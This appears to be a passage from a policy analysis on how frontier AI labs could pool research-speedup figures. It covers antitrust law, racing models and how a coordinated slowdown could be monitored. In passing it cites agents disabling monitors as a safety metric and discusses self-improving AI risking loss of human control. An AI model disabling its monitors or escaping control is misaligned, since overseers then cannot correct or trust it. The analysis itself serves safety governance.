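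Waiting three months would also make the results less useful. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work grew fast enough between February and August 2026 that, on average, a three-month-old figure would have been about 12 percentage points too low. Labs might not meet the last condition, because readers can sometimes work out one lab's figure from two successive means. Labs that computed a total among themselves with secure aggregation would have failed the first condition as written, even though no outsider would hold their figures.

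The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Officials considered it outdated and too permissive. They argued that machine learning and pricing software can make old data valuable to competitors, and that exchanging data through an intermediary can do as much harm as exchanging it directly. The withdrawal didn't make surveys that meet the old conditions illegal, but the agencies might now challenge them.

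### Guidance in 2026

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. A month later the agencies warned in new guidelines on labour markets that sharing pay data can be illegal even through a third party.

In 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement for the 2000 guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those asking for clear rules on AI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reported in August that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many wanted the agencies to explain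 how existing law applies.

A lab can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion or the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a specific plan but doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Just Security's article objects that these often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. That is less of a problem for a pool that publishes quarterly, since its organisers could request a letter while they negotiate the definitions. The agencies can also move faster. In 2020 they promised to answer questions about cooperation against COVID-19 within a week.

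### The Agri Stats case

Agri Stats collects prices, output and costs directly from meat companies' accounting systems, converts the data to a standard format and sells the results back to them. Participating companies made more than 90% of US broiler chicken sales, 80% of pork sales and 90% of turkey sales, according to Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration.

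The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in 2023, and six states joined the case. The government alleged that Agri Stats's reports replaced company names with codes but were so detailed that meat companies could still identify their rivals. It also alleged that Agri Stats advised the companies to raise prices, and that they used what they learned about each other to adjust output and pricing.

Agri Stats replied that its reports didn't disclose actual prices or production volumes and resembled ordinary industry benchmarking, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). It also argued that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market. The judge refused to end the case on those grounds. The parties settled on 7 May 2026, shortly before what would have been the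 first trial in decades to focus on a federal challenge to an information exchange.

The Justice Department listed the main terms, which needed a judge's approval after a 60-day period for public comments. Agri Stats would have to:

- stop selling sales reports and non-public pricing information;
- stop reporting production, costs and labour for individual companies or plants;
- offer most of its remaining reports to any interested American buyer on reasonable terms;
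- limit how recent its data are, and report to a monitor.

Farm Policy News adds that some reports must combine data from at least three companies and that the monitor could stay for up to seven years. Economic Liberties condemned the settlement as a retreat, partly because meat companies could still share some non-public data with Agri Stats. No court ruled on whether the reports were illegal, so the case gives other intermediaries some idea of what the government objects to but no binding rule. The three-company minimum is also lower than the five in the old safe harbour, and the settlement doesn't protect anyone else who adopts it.

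Omeed Assefi, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called it a "significant red flag" when companies share data with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for everyone else. That would count against showing results only to the labs that contribute data, which is a common way of encouraging labs to join. The United States and Russia restricted their missile data in this way, but governments exchanging data under a treaty don't face antitrust suits.

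### The European Union

EU competition law can be stricter. An exchange of information is illegal "by object" if it is harmful enough by its nature that the authorities don't have to prove any effect on the market. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines apply this to exchanges of commercially sensitive information that make competitors' future behaviour easier to predict. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an exchange can be illegal by object without any other collusion, in a case about Portuguese banks that had shared planned loan terms. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

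The Commission is less concerned about data from enough companies that nobody could easily recognise one of them, and about data too old to show what a company will do next. It sets no fixed number of contributors or age that guarantees an exchange is safe. Few labs could meet the test on numbers. In 1992 the Commission banned an exchange of detailed sales figures, without prices, among tractor makers in Britain, where four companies had about 80% of the market.

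### Reporting to government and publishing to everyone

Filing figures with a regulator doesn't disclose them to rival labs, so it is the safest route under antitrust law, as long as the regulator designs the form and the labs don't agree among themselves what to put in it. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill of this kind, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government's AI testing centre track how far AI systems can develop later models by themselves.

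Labs can still risk breaking competition law if they coordinate how they deal with the government. Just Security's article gives the example of a 30-day government review before a model's release. A lab could offer 90 days on its own, but if several labs agreed to offer 90 days so that none would lose ground to the others, a court might see an agreement to delay their products.

Publishing a pooled figure also lowers the risk, because customers, smaller developers and investors learn as much as the labs do. The Agri Stats settlement lets a subsidiary keep selling its price reports, which are less detailed and open to any buyer. A quarterly public count of how many labs have passed a threshold would fit this model well, because it reveals no costs and is too coarse to help a lab plan its next training run. The organisers would also have to keep the labs from seeing a more detailed version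 or discussing the results privately.

### Keeping to safety

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share only safety information, and they have been cautious even about that. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that they had discussed how to detect distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model), but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

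A safety purpose doesn't excuse an information exchange that reduces competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because courts applying the rule of reason weigh effects on competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Limiting an exchange to safety information helps only because that information is less useful to a competitor. The number of times an agent disabled a monitor, for example, is less useful than a research speedup, which measures how fast a lab is developing its next product. A pool of speedups would therefore have to rely on aggregation, delay and publication instead.

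Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperation that is clearly beneficial. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Miller is probably right about publishing an average of the labs' metrics, but labs' lawyers have to consider lawsuits as well as regulators. A winning plaintiff can collect three times its losses, and any one defendant may have to pay the whole group's damages.

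### The cyber exemption

For similar reasons, companies once hesitated to warn each other about hackers. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Congress went further in December 2015 and exempted such sharing from the antitrust laws. Just Security's article argues that the statute may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer.

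The exemption covers technical details of cyberattacks and defences against them, so it wouldn't cover figures on a lab's research speedup or how the lab divides its compute. It has also been at risk of expiring, since Congress renewed the law in February 2026 only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### An exemption for AI

The main proposal for AI copies the 2015 law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would let companies exchange information about six kinds of AI security risk. One is AI that improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of another listed danger, such as a loss of human control. Just Security's article supports the bill, and its writers belong to the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors.

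A pool of research speedups might qualify, but the labs would carry much of the burden.

1. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange served another purpose.
2. Each lab that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for anything else.
3. They couldn't exchange price or cost information. This would probably exclude salaries and could exclude the share of research spending that goes to compute.

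The second condition is hard to meet for a speedup, because a lab can't easily ignore one when planning. Labs that publish the result need the exemption less.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay developing or releasing AI if they first notified the Justice Department. An earlier version, Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also required notice to the FTC and would have removed labs' protection if either agency decided that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill leaves more of that decision to a court, where the government could still stop a delay by showing that the delay was likely to increase the risks overall.

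Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill before negotiations over it (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The idea became much more controversial in September, when Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an exemption to let rivals coordinate it. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because the combination could shut out new competitors (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later described a similar reaction from the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another structure for safety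 talks.

Days after Ferguson's remarks, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit doesn't concern a pool of figures, but a plaintiff could argue that labs use one to check that nobody is cheating on such an agreement. Organisers should therefore keep the pool separate from any talks about the pace of development, with different staff and a written rule against discussing future plans.

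Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety despite federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine from 1943, federal antitrust law doesn't reach private conduct that a state has clearly chosen to permit and actively supervises. For example, New York's new AI office could run a pool if the legislature authorised it, reviewing the definitions and approving each release. The labs would have no protection if a state passed a law but left them to run the pool unsupervised. Even a well-supervised pool would remain subject to EU law if its members sold their models in Europe.

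## Whether sharing calms or intensifies the race

A pool can comply with competition law and still do harm if its results make labs race harder. In models of how rivals behave when they learn about each other's progress, the effect depends mostly on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth.

### When knowing your rivals makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and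 a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on how close the second team is. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the second team could beat a leader that chose a safety level of 0.8 by setting its own just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to it, more than the 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) it would get by letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.6, where the second team gets 0.3 either way and gains nothing by lowering its own safety. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same enmity and a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety would be 0.2, and the race would end in disaster 80% of the time.

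A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, because a strong team assumes it is probably ahead. A disaster is then likely only if every team is weak, whereas with full information it's enough for the top two to be close. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 |
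|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The middle column shows what Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". The right-hand column shows an exception. When rivals are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, sharing everything is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share in those conditions and to keep their knowledge private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

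### When ignorance is worse

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states through a number m, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

When m is 1, a state that gains a lead of 0.1 by cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 52%, so it has little reason to cut them. When m is 20, the same lead raises its chance to 88%. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

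Public information leads states to compete less when they learn they are far apart, and to cut corners when they learn they are close. The calming effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, as it often does early in a new field. The intensifying effect is stronger near the end of a race, when everyone can see what it takes to win.

For frontier labs, the model's prediction depends on whether the automation of AI research will compound or stall, which participants at CSET's workshop disagreed about. If it compounds, a small lead today could become decisive, and publishing labs' progress might be dangerous. If it stalls on work that AI can't do, a small lead matters much less and publication should help. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that competitors who expect fast, predictable progress probably also believe the race is decisive. By that test, labs are in the dangerous range, since OpenAI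 aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the model assumes one final race for one prize, while labs release new models every few months and can recover from falling behind.

The missile gap shows how ignorance can intensify a race. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In early 1960, the United States officially estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The United States built up its own force quickly, partly because it believed it was behind.

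The belief was wrong. According to a declassified intelligence estimate from September 1961, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers that could fire on the United States. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with correcting the error. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared its real numbers.

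That may be too optimistic. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles, most of them built after it knew the gap didn't exist. The Air Force's intelligence chief rejected the new estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. So ignorance helps explain why the buildup started, but not its size. The case also doesn't support every kind of disclosure, because the Soviet Union had volunteered its false figures. A lab that publishes an inflated research speedup could frighten its rivals in the same way.

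### Publishing nearly everything

Others argue that much of this information shouldn't be secret. When OpenAI published its research figures in September, it wrote that it and other companies should be "required to publicly track our progress" towards recursive self-improvement. It argued that people can't democratically decide how fast AI should develop, or whether companies should automate AI research at all, without knowing what is happening inside the labs. OpenAI still intends to balance openness against security and the protection of proprietary information.

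The Institute for Progress wants labs to publish many figures, including how they divide their compute, how their research headcount is changing, how often people review AI work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It considers the commercial and geopolitical concerns "manageable" because most leading labs in the United States and China probably already understand the general science, such as how performance improves with more compute. It also argues that, although each company's efforts to automate research are secret, the public interest in them outweighs the commercial harm of disclosure. The institute would exempt breakthroughs that foreign labs don't yet have.

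The institute's first reason doesn't cover how a lab divides its compute, which rivals don't know. The second is a fair answer to a lab's worry about profits, but not to Armstrong and colleagues' worry that disclosure could endanger the public. The institute also opposes a legal duty to publish these figures. It would limit legal mandates to matters such as risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave. For the rest, it hopes that employees and bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum will revive the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 in detail. But if publication is voluntary, a lab can still withhold figures whenever that benefits it.

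The most radical proposal, part of a plan for an agreement between the United States and China, would make almost all AI research public immediately, including algorithms, code and experiments, but keep trained models inside secure data centres. Its proponents argue that labs would have little reason to race for better algorithms if their rivals saw every discovery at once. Outside experts could also check safety claims, and cheating on the agreement would be harder to hide. The main drawback is that secret projects could copy the research. The proponents guess, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak this way, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities. They also expect leading companies and much of the US government to oppose the plan.

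Sharing the research itself, as this proposal would, takes away much of the advantage of being ahead, while publishing a research speedup lets rivals know that someone is ahead and leaves the advantage intact. A milder proposal would require each lab to let researchers at other labs use any model its own staff use. That would also reduce the reward for automating research first, but would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by helping slower labs catch up.

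### Three possible releases

Pools would publish much less than this. Suppose five labs have research speedups of 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.2.

| What is public | What outsiders learn | What the lab at 1.4 learns | What the lab at 3.2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 2.0 | AI doubles the pace of research at the average lab | The other four average 2.15 | The other four average 1.7 |
| One lab is above 2 | Somebody has passed the threshold | A rival has passed, but not which one | No rival has passed |
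| One named lab is at 3.2 | Which lab it is, and its speed | That rival is more than twice as fast | Nothing new |

How a lab responds to the mean depends on what it believed before. If the lab at 1.4 had believed Anthropic's staff estimate of a fourfold gain and assumed its rivals had achieved the same, an average of 2.15 would calm it. If it had thought everyone was near 1.4, the same number would alarm it, and it might spend less time on testing. The mean also doesn't show whether the lab could realistically catch up. The lab at 3.2 might relax on learning that the others average 1.7, but it couldn't be sure it was ahead, because three labs at 1 and one at 3.8 would give the same average.

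A count of one is more reassuring for the leader, which learns that no other lab is above 2 and that it has room to be careful. The count becomes risky when it rises to two, because each of the two fastest labs then learns that it has a rival past the threshold. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals at the top cause the disasters. Publishing only "at least one" would keep both labs from learning this.

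Naming the lab at 3.2 gives rivals the most to act on. They could try to hire its staff, and investors might move money towards it. A research speedup measures a lab's rate of progress rather than how far it has got, so a rival that is ahead can also use it to estimate when it will be overtaken. If progress is proportional to speedup, a lab at 3.2 gains 1.2 years of ordinary progress each year on a lab at 2.0. If the slower lab is ahead by 0.6 years of ordinary progress, it will be overtaken in six months, which gives it a strong reason to rush its next release.

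The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had a similar effect. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme, but he did after Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. A lab too far behind to catch up might instead give up on the frontier and sell applications built on other companies' models.

### What the July letter asked for

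On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

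The open letter's signatories wanted governments to have the means to arrange a slowdown later. They were not asking for one now, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Pachocki went further in September, calling on companies to slow down voluntarily and supporting mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. That month, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urging the labs to coordinate on pace.

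### Why a slowdown would need the figures

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why no lab can easily stop alone. Suppose two labs each get 2 points a month if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each lab scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 2.

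Monitoring can change this. Suppose the labs agree to slow down for a year, and the agreement collapses as soon as one catches the other cheating. A cheater gains a point each month until it is caught and loses a point each month afterwards. If its rival finds out after three months, the cheater gains 3 points and loses 9, but if discovery takes nine months, it gains 9 and loses 3. A cheater comes out ahead whenever it stays hidden for more than six months, so a yearly report would be too slow to hold the agreement together.

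An agreement also needs a rule for when the slowdown starts. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. Labs that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff from that work to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. Even then, AI could improve much faster than it does today. A pooled count of labs past a threshold could trigger the slowdown.

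Checking compliance would take much more detail. In August OpenAI put extra security restrictions on a model called Astra. Over the following week, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59% on models of that class but rose by 17% on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. An inspector who looked only at Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, although the total had barely changed. To verify a slowdown, inspectors would need each lab's full breakdown of how it uses its computing power, which Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive.

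To check that labs are keeping an agreement, someone has to see each lab's figures, because a pooled figure wouldn't identify a lab that broke it. If five labs agreed that agents would use at most 10% of their compute for research, and one secretly kept using 20% while the others used 10%, the average would be 12%. Every honest lab would know that somebody was cheating but not who, and all of them might start racing again. The public needs to learn only whether each named lab stayed within the limit.

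Negotiators might also need to know how far apart the labs are to design a deal. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact prevents a race only for certain gap sizes. The labs could give their figures to a mediator, who would tell them whether such a deal was possible but not exactly how far apart they were.
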